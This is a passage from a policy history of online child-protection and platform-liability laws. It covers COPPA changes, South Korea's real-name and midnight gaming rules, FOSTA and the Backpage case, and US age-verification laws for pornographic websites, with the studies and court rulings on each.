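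Judge George Wu objected, writing in a tentative ruling that without more details he could not tell whether the settlement was "a durable remedy" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). On September 21 he refused to end the old order on the government's request alone, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) described the ruling as a rejection of the whole deal, although only the last $100 million depended on ending the order.

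The FTC also amended its rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A service now needs separate permission from a parent before it shares a child's data with other companies for purposes such as targeted advertising. It may not keep the data indefinitely, and the definition of personal information includes fingerprints, voiceprints and face templates. The actual-knowledge standard did not change because it is in the statute, which only Congress can amend.

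### Raising the age

Senators Markey and Bill Cassidy want to extend the Act to everyone under 17. Their bill, known as COPPA 2.0, would let teenagers from 13 to 16 consent for themselves and would ban targeted advertising to them and younger children. The Senate approved a version in July 2024 in a package that passed 91 to 3, but the House did not vote on it, and the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025. A separate Senate bill, the Kids Off Social Media Act, would turn the companies' own ban on under-13s into law. Australia went further in December 2025, when it began requiring large social networks to keep out children under 16.

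If Congress raised the age and kept the actual-knowledge standard, services would have the same reason to avoid learning the ages of a much larger group. COPPA 2.0 would extend the standard to knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", so a company could not ignore obvious signs, such as a profile that names a primary school. Companies would then gain much less by not asking users' ages. The change would also encourage services to check everyone's age, including adults', as many states now require of pornographic websites.

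Such checks are harder to get past than a birth-date question, but children interviewed for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) described trying to do so by borrowing friends' accounts or using details from parents and siblings. One 14-year-old suggested a fake school ID. Interviews cannot show how often these methods work. Age checks also create a legal problem under the Act, because a service may have to collect a child's face scan or identity document before a parent has consented. In February 2026 the FTC said it would not take action against companies that collect such data only to determine a user's age, if they protect it and delete it promptly.

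## 2007 to 2021: South Korea's real-name rule and night-time gaming ban

South Korea required websites to identify their users, whereas the American children's privacy law had given companies a reason not to. From July 2007, large sites had to check people's identity before letting them comment. From November 2011, online games had to shut out children under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. Both laws achieved much less than their sponsors had promised. The Constitutional Court struck down the main part of the real-name rule in 2012, and the National Assembly repealed the gaming ban in 2021.

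### Identity checks for commenters

In 2005 a woman on a South Korean subway train refused to clean up after her dog. Another passenger posted photographs of her, and within days strangers had identified her and were asking for information about her parents. Politicians also had grievances, because rumors about candidates had spread online during the 2002 presidential election. The Assembly's first real-name rule covered only forums about elections. Several celebrities then killed themselves, and many people blamed malicious comments. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) described the push for a wider rule as bipartisan.

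The abuse was often vicious, but legislators had little evidence that anonymity caused it. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) points out that most large Korean sites already checked the identity of anyone who opened an account.

The Constitutional Court of Korea described the rule in its 2012 judgment, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*. A commenter usually entered a name and a resident registration number, which the government assigns to every citizen, and a credit-rating agency confirmed that they matched. The commenter could then post under a nickname. The site had to keep the identity record until six months after the post came down, so if a post was never removed, the site might have to keep the record indefinitely. A site that ignored an order to comply faced a fine of up to 30 million won, about $30,000.

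The rule first applied to news sites with at least 200,000 daily visitors, and to web portals and sites for user-generated content with at least 300,000. In January 2009, three months after the suicide of the actress Choi Jin-sil, the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site. The number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, left out blogs and social networks because it considered them private.

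### What happened to the comments

The two largest portals, Naver and Daum, began checking users' identities on July 1, 2007, a few weeks early. That month the Taliban kidnapped 23 South Koreans in Afghanistan, and commenters on Korean portals called for the hostages' execution. Kim (2007) reported in *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System* that the ministry responsible was worried because the new checks had not stopped such posts.

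The regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percent, according to Poynter (2012). Korean press reports gave the change as 0.9 percentage points, from 13.9 to about 13 percent of all comments, which would mean the rule removed roughly one malicious comment in fifteen.

Cho and Kim found a larger effect on one portal's political forum, where people used nicknames. The share of posts containing at least one of 34 swear words fell from 5.16 percent in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71 percent in the 60 days after. It hardly changed on a newspaper's forum that had always displayed real names. Over the same months of 2006, the share on the portal's forum had risen.

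Cho and Kim's results conflict about whose behavior improved. In the totals, swearing declined most clearly among frequent posters. But when they followed individuals who had sworn before the rule, those who rarely posted improved, and heavy users became more likely to swear again. They also had no similar forum not covered by the rule for comparison, and a presidential campaign in late 2007 changed what people were arguing about.

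*An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010) compared posts on another portal just before and after the rule. Original posts stayed as abusive as before, but replies became milder, mainly because fewer people answered one insult with another. Fewer people took part, whereas Cho and Kim found no lasting drop in participation on the forums they studied.

By the April 2012 general election, the regulator had said it would give up the rule, and some news sites had already stopped checking. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, compared political comments on 26 news sites during the campaign. Mandatory checks did not reduce abuse and may have increased it. Comments were milder when people chose to log in with a social-network account, which showed their profile to other readers. Commenters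 may care more about what readers think of them than about a record that only the site and the police can see. But sites chose whether to keep checking and commenters chose how to log in, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The rule probably calmed some quarrels on some forums, at least for a few months. None of these studies measured the harm to victims or tested whether the rule achieved its other purpose, helping victims identify people who had libeled them.

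### Stolen records and foreign competitors

In July 2011 hackers stole the personal information of about 35 million users of the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, both owned by SK Communications, in a country of about 49 million people. The data included names, mobile numbers and email addresses, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea* (2011), which reported a month after the theft that the government planned to scrap the real-name rule.

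The rule was only partly to blame. Many sites had collected resident numbers before 2007, and they could have used an outside service to verify people without building such large databases. Still, the law required sites to keep identity records they might otherwise have deleted. In February 2012 the regulator announced that sites would have to stop collecting resident numbers that August and destroy the ones they held within two years, according to The Next Web's *New regulations will forbid Korean websites from collecting IDs to verify users* (2012).

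The lower threshold of 2009 also covered YouTube's Korean site. Google refused to check identities and turned off uploads and comments there. Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech* describes how users could get both back by choosing another country in their settings. The regulator did not penalize Google, and in 2010 it exempted YouTube on the grounds that domestic rules could not reach the site. Korean companies complained that they were paying for security and identity checks while a foreign competitor avoided both. The difference became more obvious as Facebook and Twitter, which were also exempt, grew.

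A portal official quoted in Asia Economy's *Political Circles Snapping at Every Opportunity* said that the rule had sent Korean platforms into gradual decline while YouTube benefited. It is hard to say how much of this the rule caused, because YouTube also grew quickly in countries without a real-name rule, and Caragliano found that Korean services had kept their dominant position at the time.

### The 2012 judgment

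The online newspaper *Media Today* and three people who had tried to comment anonymously challenged the rule. On August 23, 2012, all eight judges who heard the case found the rule unconstitutional.

The judges accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a suitable means. They rejected the argument that the rule amounted to censorship, because it applied regardless of a comment's content. But they objected that the rule treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers", and held that it restricted more speech than necessary. Police could already trace many offenders through their internet addresses, sites could remove or block unlawful posts, and victims could sue. A person determined to hide could use someone else's name and number.

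The judges also criticized how the rule worked in practice. The regulator used estimates of visitor numbers to decide which sites the rule covered, and it was unclear how to count repeat visits or users abroad. Foreigners without a resident number could not comment at all. Other people might stay silent because they did not know exactly what was illegal. Government critics had good reason to be careful, because in 2009 prosecutors had charged Park Dae-sung, who had written pessimistic posts about the economy under the name Minerva. A court acquitted him.

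The government had little evidence of benefits to weigh against these harms. The judges noted that the regulator's own research contained no evidence of a significant drop in defamatory or insulting posts, and that Korean users were moving to foreign sites and mobile social networks. The judges did not discuss the decline in swearing that Cho and Kim had found, but that finding would not have answered their point about less restrictive methods. In *Anonymity, Privacy, and Expressive Equality*, Leitner (2015) thought the Court had missed the main harm, which was that identity checks are hardest on people who already have little power.

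Some identity checks survived. The Court upheld the separate rule for election periods in 2015 and struck it down only in January 2021. Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System on Public Institution* that the Court voted five to four in December 2022 to uphold checks on message boards run by public institutions.

Most of the public still supported the idea. In October 2019, just after the death of the singer Sulli, 69.5 percent of people in one poll wanted real names on comments, according to the opposing essays in *Internet Real-Name System* (Sohn and Jeong, 2019). *Controversy brews over online quasi-real name system* (Shin, 2021) reports that 80 percent were in favor in another poll a year later. The regulator's chairman said in 2019 that he would support a new law, and in 2021 an Assembly subcommittee took up a bill to make sites display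 commenters' user IDs. But the 2012 judgment made it difficult to restore the old rule. Even Jeong, a law professor who wants real names back, accepts that a new system would have to work differently.

Since July 2026, the South Korean statute that once contained the real-name rule has included new rules against false and manipulated information. An industry body found that the rules applied to none of the posts in the first 27 cases. Lee (2026) reported in *Two Months Since the False and Manipulated Information Act Took Effect* that reviews and promotional posts outnumbered political fake news. This looks like an early attempt to repurpose the rules, though 27 cases are too few to show a pattern.

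### The ban on playing after midnight

In March 2010 South Korean police arrested a couple whose baby had starved while they spent their nights in an internet café, raising a virtual child in an online game. The case became a symbol of gaming addiction, although the players were adults. The Assembly passed its night-time gaming ban for children the next year. Supporters wanted to prevent addiction and give teenagers more sleep. Doctors disagreed about whether heavy gaming was an addiction, and the World Health Organization did not adopt gaming disorder as a diagnosis until 2019.

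The ban applied mainly to online computer games. The government postponed applying it to most phone and tablet games, then kept extending the exemption, which mattered more as smartphones spread. About two in five South Koreans already owned a smartphone when the ban began, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to overhaul controversial online identification law* (2011), and within a few years most teenagers had one. Children could also keep playing on a computer by logging in with a parent's resident number. A month after the ban began, TechSpot reported that a panel commissioned by a gaming website had found only a "nominal" effect.

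Jiyun Choi, Hyunseok Cho and colleagues (2018) treated the ban as a natural experiment in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use*. They used national surveys from 2011 to 2015 to compare about 142,000 adolescents aged 15 or under with about 102,000 who were 16 or over. In 2012, daily internet use in the younger group fell by 3.6 minutes relative to the older group. The difference was 3.2 minutes in 2013, and by 2014 it was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers found no effect on internet addiction or sleep.

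The small average drop could reflect a larger effect on a few children. If only 5 percent of the younger group had been playing after midnight, an overall drop of 3.6 minutes would mean a drop of more than an hour for each of them. A change that large would probably have improved their sleep, but the surveys showed no improvement. The study measured all internet use rather than gaming, so it cannot show how many children went to bed and how many switched to their phones.

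### Minecraft for adults only

In 2021 Microsoft, which owns *Minecraft*, began moving players of the original computer version to accounts that worked with its Xbox network. In South Korea, Microsoft allowed only people aged 19 or over on that network, because this was simpler than building a system to block younger children at midnight. As a result, a game that children played all over the world became adults-only in South Korea.

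The law required Microsoft to exclude children under 16 for six hours a night, but Microsoft's policy excluded everyone under 19 all day. Facebook over-complied in the same way by banning children under 13. Microsoft could afford its policy because South Korea was a small part of its market.

Players protested, and in August 2021 the government said it would abolish the ban. The Assembly voted for repeal on November 11, effective January 1, 2022, according to ungovr's *South Korea*. The country kept a system that lets parents choose which hours their children can play.

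### Why the laws could be undone

The Constitutional Court struck down the real-name rule in 2012 but upheld the gaming ban in 2014 by seven votes to two. Measured results mattered most when someone had to justify the law. In the 2012 case, the judges weighed the lost speech against the benefits, and the regulator's weak figures counted against the rule. No one had to justify the gaming ban in the same way after the 2018 study, and repeal took another three years.

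Both laws also covered a shrinking part of the activity they were meant to control, because commenters could move to Facebook or Twitter and children could play on their phones. Korean companies could point to foreign competitors that escaped the real-name rule. Opponents of the gaming ban could cite *Minecraft*, an example that any parent could understand.

Political change probably explains the timing of the gaming repeal better than it explains the timing of the real-name judgment. By 2021 many people who had grown up with online games could vote, and a presidential election was months away. The parental system also let legislators support repeal without seeming to abandon children. The Court struck down the real-name rule even though it was popular. The regulator had begun to back away from the rule after the 2011 breach, so the rule might have ended without the Court, but a later government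 could then have restored it more easily.

In banking, other products had come to depend on South Korea's own cipher and its ActiveX add-ons. Neither the real-name rule nor the gaming ban created that kind of dependency. Once the laws ended, sites could stop checking commenters within days and game companies could switch off the midnight block, but they could not recover the personal records that hackers had stolen in 2011.

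## 2018 to 2026: The sex-trafficking exception to Section 230

In April 2018 Congress removed part of Section 230's protection in cases about sex trafficking. The law, FOSTA (the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act), was aimed mainly at Backpage, a classified-advertising website that had used Section 230 to defeat victims' lawsuits. Five days before President Trump signed the law, federal agents seized Backpage under older criminal statutes that Section 230 had never blocked. Lawful services closed sections or removed material to avoid the new liability, and much of the sex advertising moved to websites abroad.

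### The campaign against Backpage

In 2010 Craigslist was the leading American website for sex advertisements. It closed its "adult" section that September under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and the advertisers moved to Backpage. Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022) report in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* that Backpage earned $135 million a year by 2015. They also note that about three-quarters of the public's reports of suspected child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline involved Backpage.

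Several courts protected the site. In 2012 and 2013, federal judges blocked laws in Washington, Tennessee and New Jersey that would have punished websites for sex advertisements involving minors. In *Doe v. Backpage.com* (2016), three women said traffickers had sold them through the site when they were minors. They argued that Backpage had designed its service to help traffickers, for example by accepting anonymous payments and removing identifying data from photographs. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled that Section 230 barred the claims because these features reflected decisions about how to publish other people's advertisements, and said the remedy was legislation.

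Early in 2017 a Senate investigation found that Backpage had told moderators to delete code words for children from advertisements and publish the rest, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Small ads sex trafficking*. The women had lacked this evidence, which weakened Backpage's defense because Section 230 does not protect a company that helps to create unlawful material. In March 2018 a Massachusetts judge let one victim's claim continue because she alleged that Backpage had rewritten her advertisement. Backpage suffered a similar defeat in Florida, according to the list of related cases in law professor Eric Goldman's *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA’s Constitutionality (By Narrowing It)* (2023). Neither ruling relied on FOSTA.

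The alarm about Backpage was therefore well supported, though some claims in the wider campaign were not. Activists often said that 100,000 to 300,000 American children were sold for sex each year, but that figure came from a 2001 study of how many children were at risk.

### What the law changed

The House passed the *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (U.S. Congress, 2018) by 388 votes to 25, and the Senate passed it by 97 to 2. The act combined a House bill with a Senate bill called SESTA, so people also call it SESTA-FOSTA. It made three main changes.

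- **A new federal crime.** Anyone who runs an online service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person" can go to prison for up to 10 years. The maximum is 25 years if the offense involves five or more people, or if the operator recklessly disregards the fact that it contributed to sex trafficking.
- **Exceptions to Section 230.** Victims can sue a service under the federal trafficking statute if its conduct amounts to the crime of sex trafficking. States can prosecute conduct that would violate the federal trafficking law or, where prostitution is illegal, the new federal crime.
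- **A definition of participation.** Taking part in a trafficking venture includes "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" it.

A company reading FOSTA in 2018 could not easily tell what it had to know to be liable. The new crime required intent, its aggravated form could rest on recklessness, and the definition of participation required knowledge. The civil trafficking statute also allowed suits against businesses that "should have known" about trafficking, but FOSTA's exception to Section 230 covered only conduct that violated the criminal law. According to a later appeals ruling that Goldman quotes, two early courts required a website to have actual knowledge and two did not.

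This revived the difficulty Prodigy had faced in 1995. A service that searched its users' posts for signs of trafficking might gain the knowledge that made it liable for the posts it missed. FOSTA preserved Section 230's protection for removing posts in good faith, but that protection does not settle whether a company is liable for what it finds and leaves up.

On the day of the House vote, the Justice Department also warned that the definition of participation would require prosecutors to prove more, and that punishing conduct that predated the law raised a serious constitutional concern.

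### Three weeks in spring 2018

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 21 | The Senate passes FOSTA |
| March 23 | Craigslist closes its personals section |
| March 28 | A grand jury indicts Backpage's founders and other executives |
| April 6 | Federal agents seize Backpage |
| April 11 | President Trump signs FOSTA |

Prosecutors charged the Backpage executives with money laundering and, under a 1961 racketeering law, with using the internet to promote prostitution. A study that compares the months before and after April 2018 therefore measures the combined effect of FOSTA and the Backpage seizure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that it was "not possible" to trace changes in the market to either event.

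Craigslist's decision to close its personals is easier to attribute to the law. It closed them two days after the Senate vote and two weeks before the seizure, and told users that it could not take the legal risk without endangering its other services. The personals carried many sex advertisements, but people also used them to look for dates and friends. Since the ads were free to post, Craigslist lost little revenue by closing the section, while a single mistake could have led to a lawsuit or a prosecution.

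The closures also affected people with no connection to the sex trade. Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, lost the Craigslist listings he used to find clients, according to EFF, which represented him in a challenge to the law. Reddit banned several forums about escorts and similar arrangements the week of the Senate vote. Where the removed material was lawful, these are clear cases of over-compliance, but nobody has counted how much lawful material services removed.

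### Where the advertisements went

Zeng and colleagues examined advertisements on 14 websites from November 2017 to October 2018. The total dropped sharply when Backpage and Craigslist's personals closed, then returned to nearly its earlier level within six months. To test whether the closures had caused the growth on the other sites, they compared cities that had relied heavily on the two closed sites with cities that had used them less. Seven months after the closures, every 100 advertisements lost from the two sites had led to about 73 new ones on the others.

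About three-quarters of this increase went to offshore websites, which could still reach American customers. Doublelist, a personals site, moved its registration from the United States to Paris in March 2018. Most of the remaining sites were easy to find through Google and organized by city, much as Backpage had been.

Supporters of FOSTA can fairly say that open advertising fell, since the lost ads were only partly replaced. The fall may be larger than the 14-site count shows, because GAO heard that spam and scams had increased on the surviving advertising sites. But some sellers moved to social media and dating apps, which the count leaves out. Customers also turned more to "hobby boards", where they review sex workers, and to "sugar dating" sites, which connect people for paid relationships.

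### Fewer clues and one main prosecution

The seizure made some investigations harder. According to a 2019 FBI document cited by GAO, the bureau's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators had "significantly decreased" after Backpage closed. Agents knew the site well, and its staff generally answered legal requests for information. Foreign operators may ignore such requests, and formal requests through their governments can take months or years.

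The Adam Smith Institute's *Cracking down on Craigslist put sex workers at risk* reports that Backpage's defenders had predicted this loss when the company closed its adult section in January 2017. The prediction is an awkward argument for leaving Backpage alone, however, because a website whose records help police find victims may also have made it easier for traffickers to sell them. The FBI's statement also does not include the number of victims missed.

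Between 2014 and 2020 the Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who ran sex-advertising platforms. By March 2021 it had used FOSTA's aggravated offense in only one, against Wilhan Martono, the owner of CityXGuide. Prosecutors had charged the basic offense in an Oklahoma case in 2019, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count. No court had ordered restitution under the new provisions, and a judge had dismissed the only civil suit for damages under them.

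Department officials told GAO that the law was still new and that racketeering and money-laundering charges already worked. According to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021), supporters had said the law would help police. Gretta Goodwin, a GAO director, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it "may be premature" to call the law useless after three years, though she agreed that it had not led to many prosecutions. She added that its maximum sentence was longer than those for the usual charges. Martono later pleaded guilty.

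### Measuring violence against women

Opponents of FOSTA warned that sex workers would return to the streets and lose the chance to screen clients online. The main evidence for this concern came from economists, who used Craigslist as a natural experiment because it had opened its erotic-services section in different cities at different times between 2002 and 2010.

In *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women*, Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2017) compared cities before and after Craigslist's erotic services section opened. They counted all female homicides because police data miss many killings of sex workers. According to an abstract of the paper quoted by Econlib (2018), the section reduced the female homicide rate by 17.4 percent. They suggested that sex workers had moved indoors and found safer clients.

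Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat (2019), in *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?*, challenged the study's methods. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If safer sex work explained the whole reduction, sex workers would have to make up at least 17 percent of female homicide victims. Brewer and colleagues (2006) estimated that they made up 2.7 percent. Even if the true share were three times as high and Craigslist had prevented all of those killings, that would explain less than half of the reported effect.

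The published version, *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (2024), is more cautious. It says the service "likely" reduced female homicides by 12 to 18 percent and reported rapes by 7 to 9 percent. When a service opens in stages, the standard method can produce biased estimates because it may compare cities that get the service later with cities that already have it. The economists added checks for this bias, and these strengthen the timing evidence but do not remove the arithmetic problem.

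Zeng and colleagues looked for the opposite effect after the 2018 closures. They compared 153 cities by the number of sex advertisements per resident the two sites had carried, and found no statistically significant change in any of four outcomes. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sex trafficking | −2.5% | −33% to +28% |
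| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Female homicides | −1.6% | −23% to +20% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% | −4% to +8% |

The study found that a large rise in reported rape was unlikely. Its range of estimates for homicide is too wide to rule out an increase as large as the reduction claimed for Craigslist, and its range for trafficking includes both a substantial rise and a substantial fall. The trafficking data came from charities, police and news reports, which record only part of the crime. Zeng and colleagues think the closures had little effect because buyers and sellers quickly found other sites.

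Surveys give a more worrying picture. For *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed sex workers on behalf of the sex-worker-led collective Hacking//Hustling. Many respondents said they had lost income and found it harder to screen clients after the closures. Citywide crime figures would miss the harms they described, such as accepting clients they would once have refused. But Blunt and Wolf found respondents largely through social media and activist networks, so the results cannot show how common these harms were. Such a survey is also unlikely to reach people controlled by traffickers, or anyone who left sex work when the sites closed.

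### What victims gained

Before 2018, courts could dismiss victims' suits against Backpage before the victims obtained any company documents. FOSTA gave victims an exception to Section 230 that they could cite, even for conduct that predated the law. It also let state attorneys general sue traffickers on their residents' behalf. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court let three women pursue claims against Facebook under a state trafficking statute, and cited FOSTA as a sign that Congress accepted such suits.

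The Ninth Circuit read the exception narrowly in *Does v. Reddit* (2022). The plaintiffs claimed that Reddit had profited from forums containing sexual images of children. They lost because the court held that a victim must show that the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking.

Congress has also widened the civil trafficking statute to cover companies that "attempt to benefit" from trafficking. The full Ninth Circuit applied that change to conduct that predated it in a case about Cambodian workers, according to Law360's *Full 9th Circ. Revives Trafficking Case Against Calif. Importer* (2026). The broader statute may help some future plaintiffs, but a claim under FOSTA's exception still requires conduct that violates the criminal trafficking law.

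The largest fund for victims came from the Backpage prosecution. In November 2023 a jury convicted the executives Scott Spear and John Brunst on many counts and the founder Michael Lacey on one. It acquitted two other employees. The judge sentenced Spear and Brunst to ten years and Lacey to five, according to the docket in the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Backpage*. An appeals court released Lacey on bail in November 2024 because his appeal raised a substantial question. The case was still on appeal in June 2025, when the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2025) supported the three men.

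In December 2024 the government took ownership of more than $200 million connected to Backpage, and in July 2025 it opened a compensation program. People trafficked through Backpage, or through CityXGuide in a period starting April 8, 2018, could apply until March 31, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Compensation Is Available for Victims Trafficked Through Backpage.com and CityXGuide.com*. Agents had seized Backpage two days before the CityXGuide period began.

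### Woodhull v. United States

Koszyk, the Internet Archive, Human Rights Watch and two other plaintiffs argued that FOSTA violated the First Amendment. A judge dismissed their case in 2018, ruling that they did not face a sufficient threat of prosecution, but the appeals court in Washington revived it in 2020 (*Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States*, Justia). On July 7, 2023, the same court upheld the law by interpreting it narrowly.

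The judges read "promote or facilitate" as aiding and abetting, which means intentionally helping someone commit a crime. A person who campaigns for legal prostitution, gives sex workers general safety advice or archives old web pages does not violate the law. The judges also accepted that a civil claim under FOSTA's exception requires actual knowledge of the trafficking venture.

EFF welcomed these limits but found gaps. It is still unclear whether someone may give a particular sex worker a list of safe clients, or provide web hosting to a business known to sell sex. Goldman, who opposes the law, thinks "aiding and abetting" is itself too vague to guide a company. The ruling came more than five years after Craigslist closed its personals, and EFF saw no sign that large platforms would take risks for sex workers.

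### Separating the exception from the seizure

FOSTA is good evidence of how services react to a new exception before courts interpret it. Craigslist and Reddit acted within days of the Senate vote, when nobody knew what level of knowledge the law required. Later rulings reduced the legal risk, but by then services had been cautious for five years. Critics had predicted this over-compliance, and a clearer knowledge standard might have prevented some of it.

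The case is much weaker evidence that exceptions to liability protection push harmful businesses abroad. The seizure of Backpage would probably have scattered its advertisers even if Section 230 had stayed the same. Advertisers had moved from Craigslist to Backpage in 2010 without any change in federal law. The prosecution also shows that Section 230 was not the main obstacle to closing Backpage, though it prevented victims from suing and states from bringing many charges.

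People now cite the law in debates about AI. *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, warns that rules against online trafficking "can instead put sex workers in danger". That is plausible, and many sex workers report it, but the crime data neither confirm it nor rule it out. The review that Congress wrote into FOSTA covered only damages and restitution. In 2019 and 2022, senators proposed a federal study of how the law and the closures had affected sex workers' health and safety, but neither bill passed.

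## 2023 to 2026: Age checks for adult websites

Since January 2023, 25 American states have begun requiring pornographic websites to verify that their visitors are adults. Courts had blocked a similar federal law for a decade, but in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked everyone in almost all of the 25 states, including adults. Most adult viewing continued, on foreign sites that ignored the laws or through software that hides a user's location. Nobody has directly measured the effect on children.

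### The Child Online Protection Act

After *Reno v. ACLU*, Congress tried again with a narrower law, the Child Online Protection Act of 1998. It threatened operators of commercial websites with a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for knowingly posting material "harmful to minors", which roughly meant material that was obscene for people under 17. As under the Communications Decency Act, operators could defend themselves by showing that they had checked visitors' ages, for example with a credit card.

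The ACLU sued, and the law never took effect. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), five of the nine Supreme Court justices kept it on hold because filtering software seemed less restrictive and possibly more effective. With filters, adults without children would not have to identify themselves, and parents could turn the filter off for their own use. A filter could also block foreign pornography, while the Act reached only American websites, whose owners "simply can move their operations overseas".

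The justices sent the case back for a trial because the evidence about filters was five years old. The trial judge found that about half of sexually explicit websites were foreign and that filters generally blocked about 95 percent of such material. Payment-card companies did not allow websites to treat a card as proof of age. The judge blocked the law permanently in March 2007, and the case ended at the Supreme Court in January 2009, according to the timeline in Media Coalition's *ACLU v. Mukasey*.

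But a filter protects a child only if an adult installs it on every device the child uses, and in the 2018 study of European teenagers, home filters made little practical difference.

### Louisiana's law and Pornhub's withdrawal

Laurie Schlegel, a Louisiana state representative and sex-addiction counselor, took up age checks after the singer Billie Eilish spoke about watching pornography from about the age of 11. Schlegel's bill passed in June 2022 and took effect on January 1, 2023. It covers commercial websites where at least a third of the material is harmful to minors, but not search engines, internet providers or most social networks. People can sue a covered site for damages if it fails to check ages, and a second law let the state's attorney general seek up to $5,000 a day.

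By December 2025, 24 other states had similar laws in force, most of them closely following Louisiana's wording, according to *Can Online Activity Be Regulated* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026). The paper cites a survey in which more than half of American children reported seeing pornography before they were 13, so legislators were not exaggerating how common such early exposure was.

Louisiana's act also called pornography a public health crisis, which is harder to support. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that link teenagers' viewing with depression, low self-esteem and acceptance of sexual aggression. These studies are mostly correlational because researchers cannot ethically show pornography to children. Some of the link may therefore exist because unhappy teenagers are more likely to look for pornography.

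Pornhub obeyed the Louisiana law. Residents could prove they were over 18 with the state's digital driver's license, which gave the site no other information about them. Pornhub's Canadian owner, Aylo, later said its traffic in the state had fallen by about 80 percent. Most states that passed similar laws later had no comparable system, and Pornhub blocked all visitors there instead of asking them for identity documents. By 2026 it was available in only two of the 25 states, Louisiana and Ohio, and in Ohio it argued that the law did not apply to it.

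Blocking a whole state is over-compliance, since the laws allow any adult who passes an age check to enter. It was also a protest by Aylo, which wants phones and computers, rather than websites, to check ages. Russell Vought, a prominent supporter of the laws who became White House budget director in 2025, told undercover reporters in 2024 that supporters had wanted pornography companies to withdraw. His remark is evidence that some backers wanted this effect, but it does not show what most legislators intended.

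The next two largest sites, XVideos and XNXX, have a Czech owner and kept operating without checks. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub, already under scrutiny for hosting videos of child abuse, could not risk another scandal, while its less famous competitors expected that a foreign company would be hard to sue. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX.

### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

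Texas passed its law in 2023. It requires adult websites to verify visitors' ages using a government identity document or "transactional data", such as mortgage or employment records. *Screening Speech* (Easley, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 a day. The Free Speech Coalition, the pornography industry's trade association, sued. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the age checks 6–3.

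The justices reached a different result than in 2004 mainly because they applied an easier test. The 2004 case used strict scrutiny, which requires a government to prove that no less restrictive method would work as well. Intermediate scrutiny, which the justices applied to the Texas law, requires only that a law serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Texas therefore did not have to show that age checks were better than filters.

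In the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states' power to keep minors away from material that is obscene for them includes asking for proof of age, as shops already do. In his view, adults have a right to see the material but not to avoid the check, so the burden on them is only "incidental". He distinguished the 1998 Act because it made publishing the material a crime and offered age checks only as a defense, which he thought amounted to a ban.

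Justice Elena Kagan thought the Texas law might well survive strict scrutiny, but she wanted the state to prove its case. She pointed out that the Court had applied strict scrutiny to laws of this kind four times. She expected the law to deter some adults, because they would have to give a website information about themselves and their viewing habits, which the website might sell or hackers might steal.

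The *Paxton* ruling does not clearly extend to other websites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), obscenity is the only category of speech for which the Court has let legislatures set different limits for adults and minors. In 2011, the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. The *Paxton* majority also left open whether a state can require an age check before adults see material on a website that is not obscene for minors, which may be up to two-thirds of the site's content.

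### What each check reveals

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) reports that the most common age-check systems require either an image of the user's face or a name, email address or phone number. More private methods exist but are less common.

| Check | What the user provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Name, birth date, photograph and often an address | The record is valuable to thieves and blackmailers |
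| Face scan | An image from which software estimates age | Estimates are unreliable for people close to 18 |
| Payment card | Card details | Some minors have a card or can borrow one |
| Email address or phone number | A contact detail that a company compares with other records | An old account does not prove who is using it |
| Digital identity | In a good design, only proof of being over 18 | Few adult websites accept it |

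Most websites hire another company to do the checking. France requires at least one option with "double anonymity", in which the website does not learn who the visitor is and the checking company does not learn which website they want. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) points out that visitors have to take this on trust. Four of the websites it examined in France also accepted a ticket that was meant to be sold in shops to customers who showed identification, but the researchers went looking for one and found no shop that sold it.

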